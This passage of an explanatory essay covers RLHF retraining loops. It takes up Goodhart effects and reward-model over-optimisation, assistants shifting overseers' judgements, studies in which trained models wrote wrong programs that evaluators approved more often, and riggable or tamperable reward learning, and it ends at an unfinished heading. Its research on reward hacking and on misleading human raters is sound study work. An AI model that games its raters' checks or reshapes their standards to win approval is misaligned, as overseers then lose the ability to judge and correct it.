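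To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent, such a test needs about 80 of the model's mistakes in each half. That takes about 800 drafts per half if the model gets one in ten wrong, and 8,000 if it gets one in a hundred wrong.

Some parts of quality have no independent outcome to check against. Nobody can look up which of six strangers in photographs is a financial manager, or whether a terse style is better than a chatty one. Some apparent matters of taste do have measurable consequences, such as how long a newcomer takes to change the code. For the rest, whether a person has learned something or absorbed the model's standards depends on which of their changing preferences should count, and measuring outcomes can't decide that.

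## How does this differ from ordinary Goodhart effects?

Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. People usually state *Goodhart's law* as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A *Goodhart effect* here means that a measure stops tracking its target because someone optimises the measure.

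The standard remedy for ordinary Goodhart effects in language models is to collect fresh ratings and refit the reward model. This works only if the ratings still track quality. If overseers copy the assistant's labels or have adopted its standards, their fresh ratings agree with the reward model, and refitting doesn't correct the error. The two problems can look alike until developers collect fresh ratings.

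### Optimising a fixed score

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from its target. In the *regressional* case, the score is quality plus some error, so selecting the highest scores also favors errors that raise the score. If quality and error vary equally and independently, a draft that scores three points above average is expected to be only 1.5 points better than average. In the *extremal* case, the score and quality are correlated in the usual range but not beyond it. For example, adding comments to code may help readers until a function has more comments than code.

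In the *causal* case, the score is based on something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful programmers tend to add tests, so drafts with tests are better on average, but an assistant can raise its score without improving its code by adding tests that check nothing. In the *adversarial* case, someone with other goals, such as a contractor whose pay depends on approvals, knows the measure and exploits it.

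Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters so that they could check every answer against it. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised an assistant against those. As training went on, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called *over-optimisation*. According to Wolf and colleagues, who built on this work, more training data and larger reward models reduce it.

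In the first round of their own experiments, Wolf and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far training had moved the assistant from its starting point. This divergence is the average logarithm of how much likelier the trained assistant is than the original to write the trained assistant's answers. Beyond a divergence of about 200, the gold score collapsed and became negative.

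For example, suppose there are two drafts of the logout change. The plain draft has a quality of 1.0 and a score of 1.0. The other has far too many comments and a quality of only 0.2, but the reward model gives it a score of 1.5 because it was trained only on lightly commented code. Training moves the assistant from the plain draft to the commented one, so the average score rises by 0.5 while quality falls by 0.8.

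Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model predicts that the commented draft will win 62 per cent of its comparisons with the plain one, but overseers with sound judgement choose it only 31 per cent of the time. About ten fresh comparisons are enough to show a difference that large.

### Refitting on sound ratings

Wolf and colleagues tested how well refitting the reward model remedies Goodhart effects when the ratings stay sound. In each of four rounds, an assistant with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer from each pair. The researchers then refitted a much smaller reward model and optimised the assistant against it.

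Over-optimisation shrank from round to round. In the later rounds, the gold score stayed positive even at the high divergences where it had collapsed in the first round. Most of the improvement came early, and it levelled off after about three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round with every method tested.

The methods differed mainly in what they carried over from earlier rounds. Training the reward model on all the ratings collected so far worked best, ahead of using only the latest batch or a constant-size sample. Averaging reward models from different rounds did not beat using the latest one, although some combinations of larger reward models came close to the best method.

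Restarting each round's training from the original assistant was the most robust choice. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's assistant, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A better reward model could not undo the damage, partly because long optimisation had left the assistant with little variety in its answers.

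These results are fairly encouraging for a developer whose raters have good judgement. The reward model is wrong about some drafts, the assistant starts writing those drafts, and the next ratings correct the reward model. This correction depends on the raters' judgement staying fixed, as the gold model's did.

### Errors that survive sound ratings

Refitting the reward model can also fail when every rating is exactly right. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies this case in a loop where the true quality of a draft never changes. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed while optimising the assistant, although the assistant's drafts will become the reward model's next training set.

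They describe the loop as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. Training the assistant is the leader's move, and refitting the reward model is the reply. A leader who took the reply into account would maximise what they call the *effective reward*. If $x$ is a request together with a draft, and $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the reward model after refitting, it is

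$$\tilde r(x) = r_\phi(x) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x)\rangle .$$

The first term is the ordinary score. In the second, $I(x)$ is the *influence* of the draft, meaning how the parameters $\phi$ would shift if $x$ had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that most raises the average score of the assistant's current drafts. The product of the two is positive if rating more drafts like $x$ would make the next reward model give the assistant higher scores, and negative if it would lead to lower scores.

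When the reward model minimises squared error against true quality $q$, the second term becomes

$$-\big(r_\phi(x)-q(x)\big)\,k(x),$$

where $k(x)$ is larger the more $x$ has in common with the drafts the assistant usually writes. An overrated draft therefore loses points, because writing it would lead to ratings that pull the scores down. If $k$ is 0.5 for the commented draft, its effective reward is $1.5 - 0.5 \times 1.3 = 0.85$. The plain draft, whose score is accurate, keeps its 1.0 and wins.

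Ordinary training drops this term, and the assistant moves towards whatever the current reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call the result *alignment collapse*. New ratings may correct the error in one area, but by then the assistant has moved to another area where the reward model has few ratings, and the cycle repeats.

A loop can also settle on a bad draft. Gauthier and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simple linear reward model, and a one-dimensional version shows how it happens. Suppose drafts differ only in their amount of commenting $c$, and quality peaks at 10 when $c=3.5$:

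$$q(c) = 10\,e^{-0.3(c-3.5)^2}.$$

The constants come from their simulation, with the best value of $c$ rounded. The reward model can only score a draft as $wc$, where $w$ is its one adjustable number. The assistant maximises that score minus a drift penalty of $0.1c^2$, so it writes drafts with $c = 5w$.

If $w$ starts at 0.2, the assistant writes drafts with $c=1$, which are better than their score, so each small update raises $w$ and the assistant comments more. It reaches the best amount of commenting when $w=0.7$, but the score there is only 2.45 while the quality is 10, so the updates keep raising $w$ and the assistant comments too much. The loop stops at $c\approx5$, where the score and the quality are both about 5. The reward model is now exactly right about the drafts the assistant writes, but it gives the best draft a score of 3.5 when its quality is 10.

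Fresh ratings of the current drafts would show no problem at this stable point, but a rating of the best draft would reveal the error, because the overseers' judgement is sound. Adding that rating to the training data wouldn't help, because the reward model can only be a straight line through the origin, and no such line peaks at 3.5. The best fit to one rating of each draft is $w\approx1.6$, which moves the assistant to $c\approx8$, where quality is close to zero.

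The reward model's *capacity*, the range of patterns it can represent, makes a large difference. In a simulation with ten dimensions, where quality again had a single sharp peak, Gauthier and colleagues ran ordinary training for 4,000 rounds. When the reward model was a small network (two layers of 32 units), the assistant approached the peak and then drifted away. Using 256 units per layer largely fixed this, as did training the small network on every rating collected since the start. Training it on only the latest 500 ratings did not reliably help. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that reward models do best when they train on all earlier ratings.

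### Testing the correction on a language model

Gauthier and colleagues also added the missing term to the training of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. The model wrote eight short answers to each of 500 requests, and the training reinforced the answer with the best score. They trained only the last layer of the reward model. A frozen copy of the same language model supplied the preferences in place of people.

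True quality is unknown outside a simulation, so they tried two versions of the correction. One uses the simulated rater's true preference. The other estimates the reward model's error from how much its predictions changed at the last refit, reasoning that a refit lowers scores that were too high. They then compared the trained models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, using another language model to judge the answers.

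| Correction, compared with ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the simulated rater's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Estimates the error from the last refit | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

Only the second version can be used when the true preferences are unknown, and its advantage is slight. That advantage is statistically significant in a one-sided test ($p=0.029$) but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. The test also accounts only for variation between questions. Each method had a single training run, so another run might have ranked the methods differently.

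The simulated rater preferred text to which it assigned high probability, which is a rough proxy for human preference and a worse one for truth. Some of the sample answers from the first version decline to give information, and the judge was instructed to penalize confident falsehoods but not evasion. The experiment therefore supports the claim that accounting for the effect on the next reward model changes the outcome, but it is only weak evidence that the answers improved.

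The theory assumes that the loss is strongly convex, as does the convergence theorem for retraining. Gauthier and colleagues found that this assumption failed at all 81 points they examined for their small network, although a simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one in the theory.

### When the ratings have moved as well

None of this work lets the assistant change what people think of a draft. To see what that adds, suppose again that an overseer's rating is a weighted average of true quality and the deployed model's score, with weight $\alpha$ on quality and $1-\alpha$ on the score. The difference between the reward model's score $h$ and a fresh rating is then

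$$h - \big(\alpha q + (1-\alpha)h\big) = \alpha\,(h-q).$$

Fresh ratings therefore reveal only a share $\alpha$ of the reward model's error. The commented draft has an error of 1.3, so if $\alpha=0.1$, overseers rate it at 1.37, which is 0.13 below the reward model's score. They prefer it to the plain draft 59 per cent of the time, while the reward model predicts 62 per cent, and developers need about 1,000 comparisons to notice a difference that small.

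Retraining still corrects the error, but slowly. The commented draft's score falls below the plain draft's after five rounds, compared with one round when the ratings are sound. At $\alpha=0.01$ it takes 49 rounds. If the overseers copy the scores, the commented draft's score never falls below the plain draft's, and each round of ratings confirms the reward model's mistake. This holds whether they rate the best draft, the worst draft or a random sample. In the example with the linear reward model, by contrast, one rating of a draft the assistant had stopped writing was enough to show that something was wrong.

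Foresighted training also loses its value. The correction depends on the difference between the score and the rating, so it too shrinks to a share $\alpha$ of its proper size. With $\alpha=0.1$, the effective reward of the commented draft is 1.435 instead of 0.85, and the assistant keeps writing it.

An assistant with full foresight could make matters worse. If a reward model is fitted by least squares with a constant term and no added penalty, its average score on its training data equals the average rating. Maximising the refitted model's average score therefore maximises the average rating the assistant will receive. If ratings match true quality, this is what the developers want. But if the assistant can make overseers more generous, doing so also raises the average, and foresighted training would favour it. Gauthier and colleagues call foresighted training self-correcting, which is true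 in their model because overseers' rating standards are fixed.

Ordinary training doesn't create such an incentive, though it can still shift overseers by accident, as retraining did in the coin example. So ignoring the effect on the next reward model is a flaw when ratings are sound, but it may be a safeguard when they aren't.

### Wrong programs that people approve

People can approve more of a model's work without the work getting better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's work on the same tasks before and after training. One task was programming. People without a time limit wrote about 34 tests for each problem, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

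Because Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, they imitated the raters. In a pilot, evaluators mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the training reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

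Ten students with Python experience judged programs that the model had written before and after training, for a sample of 250 problems. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which programs came from the trained model.

| Programming task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | | 14.3 percentage points higher |
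| Share of programs that were correct | | Almost unchanged |
| Evaluators' error rate | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last row compares the two versions of the model on problems that both got wrong. The evaluators' chance of catching an error fell from about 70 to 52 per cent, although they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Evaluators can therefore catch fewer errors without putting in less effort, because the errors have become harder to find.

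The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58 per cent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on the full set of tests instead, correctness improved and approval of wrong programs rose much less.

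Results were similar on a second task, answering questions about long passages, with 35 readers who had three minutes each. With a reward model fitted to general chat preferences, approval rose by 9.4 points and the readers' error rate rose from 40.8 to 48.2 per cent.

These results are early evidence that fresh human ratings can agree with a misguided reward. A developer who refitted a reward model to the students' verdicts would have found those verdicts more favourable than before. But the students had not picked up their standards from the model. They judged programs from both versions, and they already relied on a few simple tests before the model was trained. That reliance is part of what Hardt calls the stable signal, like a lasting taste for long drafts. Training exploited an existing weakness in the raters, and ratings from people with more time or better tests would have exposed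 it.

The experiment also covers only one round of training. Nobody retrained the model on the new verdicts, so the experiment can't show whether the loop would settle there, get worse or recover.

### Disputed evidence

The size of the effect and whether ordinary RLHF caused it are in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the result by making the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs in one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. In the ICLR Blogposts version, they add that they do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

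The critique mainly concerns the training, so the human evaluations deserve more trust than the training results. The students' and readers' mistakes were measured in real people, and they show that some models' wrong answers are much harder to catch than others'. We don't know how often a correctly implemented RLHF pipeline produces such models, and the percentages above shouldn't be used to estimate it. The programming experiment also gave reason for doubt from the start, because a reward for passing two simple tests is unusually easy to exploit, however closely it matches what hurried evaluators do.

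### Rating before or after the consequences

Overseers usually rate a draft before they see what happens when someone uses it, so they have to predict the consequences, and the assistant's own words can shape that prediction. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem. For example, a shopping assistant may tell a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. The customer rates the advice highly and discovers the error only after buying.

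In simulated consultations, training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction but made the advice worse for them. Liang and colleagues instead showed the rater a plausible simulated outcome, such as the customer unpacking a television, before asking for the rating. This narrowed the gap between ratings and customers' interests.

Judging in hindsight helps because the assistant can oversell a predicted outcome more easily than an observed one. Once an overseer has seen whether idle users were logged out, the assistant's explanation of the draft matters much less.

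The remedy works less well against lasting changes in overseers. A programmer who has come to underestimate race conditions will correct herself if the outcome she sees includes one, but a race condition may take months to appear. If she has stopped caring whether colleagues can follow the code, seeing the consequences may not correct her, because she will judge them by her new criteria. A simulator that shares the assistant's blind spots may also show a logout working when the real one doesn't.

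### Does influence count as a Goodhart effect?

Wen and colleagues describe their finding as a consequence of Goodhart's law, because human approval became a less accurate measure of quality once it was the target. That seems right for their case, and it also fits the loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which training on approvals from tired raters rewards whatever makes approval easy. In both cases, training optimises the rating used to measure quality, and the rating stops tracking quality as a result. Of Manheim and Garrabrant's types of Goodhart effect, the causal type comes closest, because training changes something that affects the rating without affecting quality.

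But other ways of reaching an uninformative stable point need no optimisation. An overseer who checks less because she has seen few errors would do so even if nobody trained on her approvals. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, a fixed network shifted people's judgements, though nobody had trained it to persuade. Calling these Goodhart effects would stretch the term to cover every case of a measure going wrong.

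One way to distinguish the two is to stop training the assistant while overseers keep working with it. If optimisation drives ratings and quality apart, the gap will stop growing. If the overseers' ratings keep losing information even though the assistant hasn't changed, the cause is how they respond to it, and better reward modelling won't fix that.

Many retraining loops probably contain both a Goodhart effect and a shift in the overseers' standards. Suppose training makes summaries more confident because confident summaries win approval, which is a Goodhart effect. After a year of reading these summaries, the overseers start to see cautious ones as incompetent. Slower and more careful ratings would correct the first error but not the shift in standards.

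What developers can expect to see in each situation is as follows.

| Situation | Reward model's scores | Fresh ratings | Independent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training optimises a fixed reward model | Keep rising | Fall below the scores | Improve at first, then get worse |
| Developers refit a capable reward model on sound ratings | Move towards true quality | Disagree with the scores less each round | Improve, with smaller gains each round |
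| Ratings are sound, but the reward model is too simple or forgets old ratings | Can match the ratings of current drafts | Agree on current drafts, disagree on drafts the assistant no longer writes | Stall below the best available, or get worse |
| Raters have a fixed weakness that training exploits | Keep rising | Rise too, unless raters get more time or better tests | Flat or worse |
| The assistant has changed how overseers judge | Stay high | Largely agree, whichever drafts overseers rate and however carefully | Can stall or get worse with no sign of it in the ratings |

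## Why can the loop not detect the failure from its own data?

Developers who suspect that their assistant has changed how overseers judge will probably look at the ratings first, since they have so many. At a stable point, the ratings agree equally closely with the reward model whether the overseers checked every draft themselves or trusted its scores.

### Two explanations for the same ratings

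Suppose the score of the logout change has settled at 1. In Hardt's formula, the average rating is a stable part $s$ plus $\beta$ times the deployed score. If the overseers are independent, with $s=1$ and $\beta=0$, their average rating is 1. If they are swayed by the deployed score, with $s=0.1$ and $\beta=0.9$, their average rating is $0.1+0.9\times1$, which is also 1. Retraining returns a score of 1 in both cases, so the average rating stays the same in every later round and can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

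The developers have one equation, $s+\beta=1$, and two unknowns, so any pair of values that satisfies it fits the data equally well, including $s=0$ and $\beta=1$, where overseers copy the score. More ratings make the average more precise but don't add an equation. Other kinds of draft don't help either, because each brings its own unknown $s$, and at a stable point the average rating of every kind equals its score.

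The explanations predict different ratings only when the deployed score changes, so no number of ratings at the old score can distinguish them. Suppose the developers display a score of 1.5 next to some of the logout drafts without changing the drafts. Independent overseers still give an average rating of 1, swayed overseers give 1.45, and overseers who copy give 1.5. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, as before, about 20 ratings at the new score would distinguish 1 from 1.45, but distinguishing 1.45 from 1.5 would take about 1,600.

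This test measures only the immediate effect of the displayed score. A programmer who adopted the assistant's standards over the past year might ignore the display and give a rating of 1 both times, as an independent overseer would. To measure that influence, the developers would have to deploy a different assistant for long enough that overseers got used to it.

Similar problems arise before a loop has settled. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, point out that a model's prediction is usually a fixed function of the features of the case. The same draft always gets the same score, so the data may not show whether overseers reacted to the draft or to the score. They identify three situations in which the two effects can be separated: the developers added some randomness to the predictions, the deployed model was overparameterised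 (flexible enough that its predictions vary in ways that people's own reactions don't), or the predictions are discrete. For example, if the assistant labels drafts "ready" above some cut-off, two nearly identical drafts on either side of it get different labels, and the label probably caused any jump in their ratings.

All three methods require a record of the prediction that accompanied each rating, so developers who keep only the request, the drafts and the choice can't use these methods later.

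### Working out the influence from successive models

While a loop is still moving, the developers can work out $\beta$ from the models themselves. Hardt calls this *two-step decoding*. If a kind of draft has scores $f_t$, $f_{t+1}$ and $f_{t+2}$ in three successive models, then

$$\beta = \frac{f_{t+2}-f_{t+1}}{f_{t+1}-f_t}, \qquad s = f_{t+1}-\beta f_t .$$

This works because every round adds the same $s$, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the next. Each change in score is therefore the previous change multiplied by $\beta$.

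The swayed loop starts at a score of 0 and moves to 0.1, then 0.19. The changes are 0.1 and 0.09, so their ratio is $\beta=0.9$. With $s=0.1$, the stable point is $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$. Retraining itself would need 44 rounds to come within 1 per cent of that point. The independent loop moves from 0 to 1 and stays there, so $\beta=0$ and $s=1$.

When overseers defer more on some drafts than on others, Hardt applies the formula to each kind of draft separately. In the earlier example, the worse draft B overtakes the better draft A in the fourth round. After two rounds, A's scores were 0, 1 and 1.2, and B's were 0, 0.5 and 0.9. Decoding gives $\beta=0.2$ for A and 0.8 for B, which predicts stable scores of 1.25 for A and 2.5 for B, and therefore the reversal. It also recovers the stable parts, 1 and 0.5, which rank the drafts correctly. Decoding can't settle whether the stable part is quality or only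 a lasting taste for long drafts.

Once the scores stop changing, both differences are zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Sampling error makes it useless well before that. Suppose overseers rate each kind of draft 10,000 times per round, so that sampling error shifts each new score by about 0.01. In the first two rounds of the swayed loop, the estimate of $\beta$ is typically off by 0.14. After 20 rounds, the scores change by only 0.012 a round, and the typical error is larger than $\beta$ itself.

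Even after a real loop settles, sampling error shifts its scores a little in every round. Applying the formula to these shifts gives the wrong answer. If $\beta=0.9$, developers who fit the formula to many such rounds get about −0.05, which looks like no influence at all. The estimate is slightly negative because a chance rise in the score tends to be followed by a slight fall.

They could do better by comparing the scores themselves rather than the changes. In the swayed loop, a score that is 0.01 too high by chance makes the next round's score 0.009 too high on average, while with independent overseers the error disappears at once. The persistence of sampling errors is therefore some evidence of influence, even in a settled loop, but collecting it takes dozens of rounds, a record of every version, and overseers who stay the same throughout.

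Changes in the overseers' own views over time undermine both methods. Hardt shows that the change in the scores then mixes the model's influence with these shifts, so the ratio no longer isolates $\beta$. Suppose independent overseers gradually come to like a new coding style, and their average rating rises from 0.1 to 0.19 to 0.271. These scores match those in the swayed loop, so decoding gives $\beta=0.9$ even though the model has no influence.

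Drift in how overseers rate can also entirely hide the displayed score's influence on their ratings. Suppose the logout change has a score of 1 and the overseers begin with $s=1$ and $\beta=0$. As they check less, they put half the weight on the displayed score ($s=0.5$, $\beta=0.5$) and later nine tenths ($s=0.1$, $\beta=0.9$). The average rating is 1 in every round, so the score never moves, although a change in quality would now shift the rating by only a tenth as much as it did at first.

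### Why the usual checks look healthy

Developers normally judge a feedback loop by a few summary figures. Suppose 90 drafts in 100 are good, and the assistant correctly labels 90 per cent of the good drafts "ready" and 90 per cent of the faulty ones "not ready". One team of overseers judges the drafts for itself, and each member is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the label and of the other members. The other team copies the label.

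| Check | Team that judges for itself | Team that copies |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 74% | 82% |
| How often two overseers agree | 68% | 100% |
| Best possible accuracy at predicting a rating | 80% | 100% |
| Change in the reward model when retrained | Small and random | None |
| Correct verdicts on drafts the assistant mislabelled | 80% | 0% |

The team that copies looks better on every line except the last. The developers can't fill in that line from the ratings, because they would need to know which labels were wrong.

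The approval rate can even rise as the drafts get worse. In the model of fading scrutiny, overseers caught slightly fewer errors just after the library update and so approved slightly more drafts.

Agreement between raters measures how similar their judgements are, whichever option they favour. If two raters each prefer draft A 70 per cent of the time and decide independently, they agree in 58 per cent of cases. If the assistant then shifts both of them so that they prefer A only 30 per cent of the time, they still agree in 58 per cent.

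*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes a related argument about raters who work under the same stressful conditions. The effects of their states average out over many ratings if those states vary around a stable preference, but not if the conditions push most raters in one direction. Checks on agreement don't remove this shared bias. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and reports no measured effect, but it may also apply to raters who work with the same assistant, since that is a shared condition too. Shared influence also makes a panel's average rating less precise than the number of raters suggests. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is 0.3, the average of 100 raters is about as precise as the average of three independent ones.

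A reward model's accuracy on held-out ratings has the same weakness, since those ratings come from the same overseers. Accuracy is also insensitive to labelling errors. When Wu randomly swapped labels, the average gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers halved once about 16 per cent of the labels were swapped for a small model, and 33 per cent for a larger one. With 30 per cent swapped, the small model still ranked more than 61 per cent of pairs correctly.

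Wu then used each small reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half its labels swapped chose no better than chance, as measured by a model trained on clean labels. Yet the swapped-label model's own scores for its choices rose steadily as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen only improvement.

These errors were random, whereas an assistant's influence pushes labels in a particular direction. Another of Wu's experiments suggests that influence could do more damage than random errors for the same number of changed labels. Swapping the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the clearest 30 per cent left it largely intact. Overseers are probably most willing to defer to the assistant on close calls.

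Statistical tests detected the swaps, even at 10 per cent, but they required either several trained models to compare or a reference known to be clean, and ordinary deployments have neither.

A reward model barely changes between versions at every stable point in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues, including those where feedback no longer tracks quality, so the lack of change may falsely reassure developers.

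### The uninfluenced baseline

To tell the explanations apart, developers need judgements that the model has influenced to a different degree, ideally not at all. An *uninfluenced baseline* is a set of judgements the model has not influenced. The term can mean what overseers said before they started working with the assistant, what people who have never worked with it say, or what the current overseers would say now if the company had never deployed it.

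A baseline, meaning ratings given without the assistant's influence, shows whether the settled score is right, while the displayed-score test shows whether ratings could correct it if it were wrong. Swayed overseers give an average rating of 1.45 when the displayed score is 1.5, which could happen in two ways. If the assistant's influence adds to their own view, they would rate the logout change at 0.1 without it, and the settled score of 1 is ten times too high. If the influence displaces most of their own view, their ratings give 10 per cent of the weight to a private judgement of 1. They would then rate the change at 1 without the assistant, and the settled score is right.

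Judgements from before exposure are the easiest to collect, but each person can give them only once. A developer who didn't record them before the release can't collect them from the same people later. New overseers can supply them only if they haven't used similar assistants, and such people are probably getting rarer among programmers.

Old judgements also become outdated. A pool of drafts from three years ago may consist of short functions, while the assistant now rewrites whole services, and overseers' verdicts on the functions are weak evidence of how they would judge a rewrite. If new kinds of task replaced a quarter of the mix each year, the baseline would cover only 24 per cent of it after five years. Even a verdict that was right at the time can become wrong, for example when someone finds a security hole in a library that every approved draft used.

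People change as well. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied participants who gave their preferences in several sessions. It reports that, in three of four settings, models fitted to each person's answers from one session became less accurate over time at predicting later answers from people with unstable preferences. So if current ratings depart from an old baseline, the cause could be the assistant, the tasks or the overseers' own development.

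People who have never been exposed to the assistant can judge today's drafts, so their judgements don't go out of date in this way. But they become scarce as the assistant spreads, and those who remain are unusual. A programmer who has avoided AI tools until now may be more careful than her colleagues, or less familiar with current frameworks. If she approves 60 per cent of the drafts and they approve 75 per cent, the gap may reflect the assistant's influence on them or the kind of person who avoids it. The assistant may also have influenced her indirectly. At the software company described earlier, where most pull requests ended up with an AI label, someone who never opened the assistant would still have read its code every day.

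The ratings that the current overseers would have given without the model avoid these problems of selection and age, but nobody can observe them. To estimate them, developers need to know how far the model moved the ratings, which they can't see in a settled loop.

### When the learner can affect what it learns

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a general version of this problem, in which a system learns what to aim for from people it can also influence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks a parent which to choose. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor brings 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask. The paper calls such a learning process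 *riggable*, because the learner's actions change what it can expect to learn.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if what the learner learns depends only on facts about the world. For example, if the parents always agreed, asking either one would only reveal the answer. A process can also be influenceable without being riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program is rewarded for a win by white or by black, and the program can swap the two rewards beforehand but not the side it will play. Each reward remains equally likely, so the process isn't riggable, but the program does best by swapping the rewards and then losing on purpose.

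In simulations with a small grid, riggable learning also led the agent to avoid learning. The agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, the rules treated the two careers as equally likely to be the right one. It therefore avoided both parents and went for the banker's money, for an apparent reward of 4.9. By the parents' actual standard, its reward was −0.1, when it could have had 0.9.

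A retraining loop with $\beta=0.9$ is riggable in much the same sense, since raising the deployed score from 1 to 1.5 raises the score developers can expect to learn next from 1 to 1.45. With $\beta=0$, nothing the model does changes that expected score. The comparison is imperfect because the agent in the simulations plans ahead and picks the answer that suits it, while ordinary retraining shifts overseers without anyone planning it.

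An agent told to maximise the reward described in an envelope an hour from now can replace the contents with a reward of its own choosing. Armstrong and colleagues propose telling the agent to maximise the reward the envelope would have described if nobody had turned the agent on, so that it gains nothing by tampering. The equivalent for human feedback would be to train the assistant on the ratings overseers would have given if the company had never deployed the assistant.

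They also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for RLHF, because developers collect new ratings so that people can keep correcting the model.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, examine what such a remedy needs. One approach treats a person's true preferences as a hidden quantity and the feedback as evidence about it. This requires a *likelihood*, a rule for how probable each piece of feedback is given what the person really wants. In the logout example, choosing a value for $\beta$ means choosing this rule. A developer who assumes $\beta=0$ takes a rating of 1 at face value, while one who assumes $\beta=0.9$ concludes that only 0.1 of it comes from the overseers themselves. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer has to specify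 the likelihood, because nobody observes the true preferences and data alone therefore can't supply it.

The counterfactual approach avoids that choice. The agent pursues the reward function that people would have arrived at if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy instead. Everitt and colleagues show that, under stated assumptions, such an agent has no reason to interfere with the feedback except to learn more about that counterfactual. This doesn't guarantee that the agent estimates the counterfactual correctly. A correct estimate requires that the way people form judgements is learnable and is the same in the real and counterfactual worlds. An overseer who has adopted the assistant's standards probably breaks the second condition, because her way of judging has changed.

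The approach can also discard good corrections. Suppose the programmer sees the deployed version log out idle users and destroy their unsaved work, so she decides they should get a warning first. Under the harmless policy she would never have seen this happen, so the agent could ignore what she learned.

### Which version of a person counts?

Even if we knew exactly how a model changes people, we would still have to decide what it should aim for. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning so that a person's *cognitive state* (their preferences, beliefs and moods) can change, including in response to what the AI does. The same person may then rate the same action differently at different times.

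In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob would rate this at −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates every further one at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, converting him brings the total to −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and above 0 from the third on. Its best plan over any period of more than two steps is therefore to convert him.

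Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose ratings should count. All of them either lead to influence that people may not want or rule out nearly everything the system could do. Six are:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Objections from earlier versions of them count for nothing |
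| The person at the start | They can't change their mind, and the system may still change them |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The system has no reason to help them improve beyond that |
| One version that the designers think is right | The designers have to choose it |
| Every version, each of which must prefer the AI to no AI | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

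Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to using a person's final judgement, because raters judge an answer after they have read it and been affected by it.

Two of the other answers correspond to uninfluenced baselines, and one of these is the person at the start, before exposure. Using this baseline as the target can lock people in to what they wanted when the developers first asked, and collecting new ratings may not free them. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist at the start, he would say again that he wants to see more. This target doesn't prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an assistant that serves his initial wishes encourages him, but once he lives as a poet he hates it.

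Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from a counterfactual baseline, which is how someone's preferences would have evolved if the system had done nothing. They acknowledge that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. If one company withdrew its coding assistant, the programmers who used it would presumably switch to another company's and pick up habits from that one instead.

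### Is there a neutral baseline for values?

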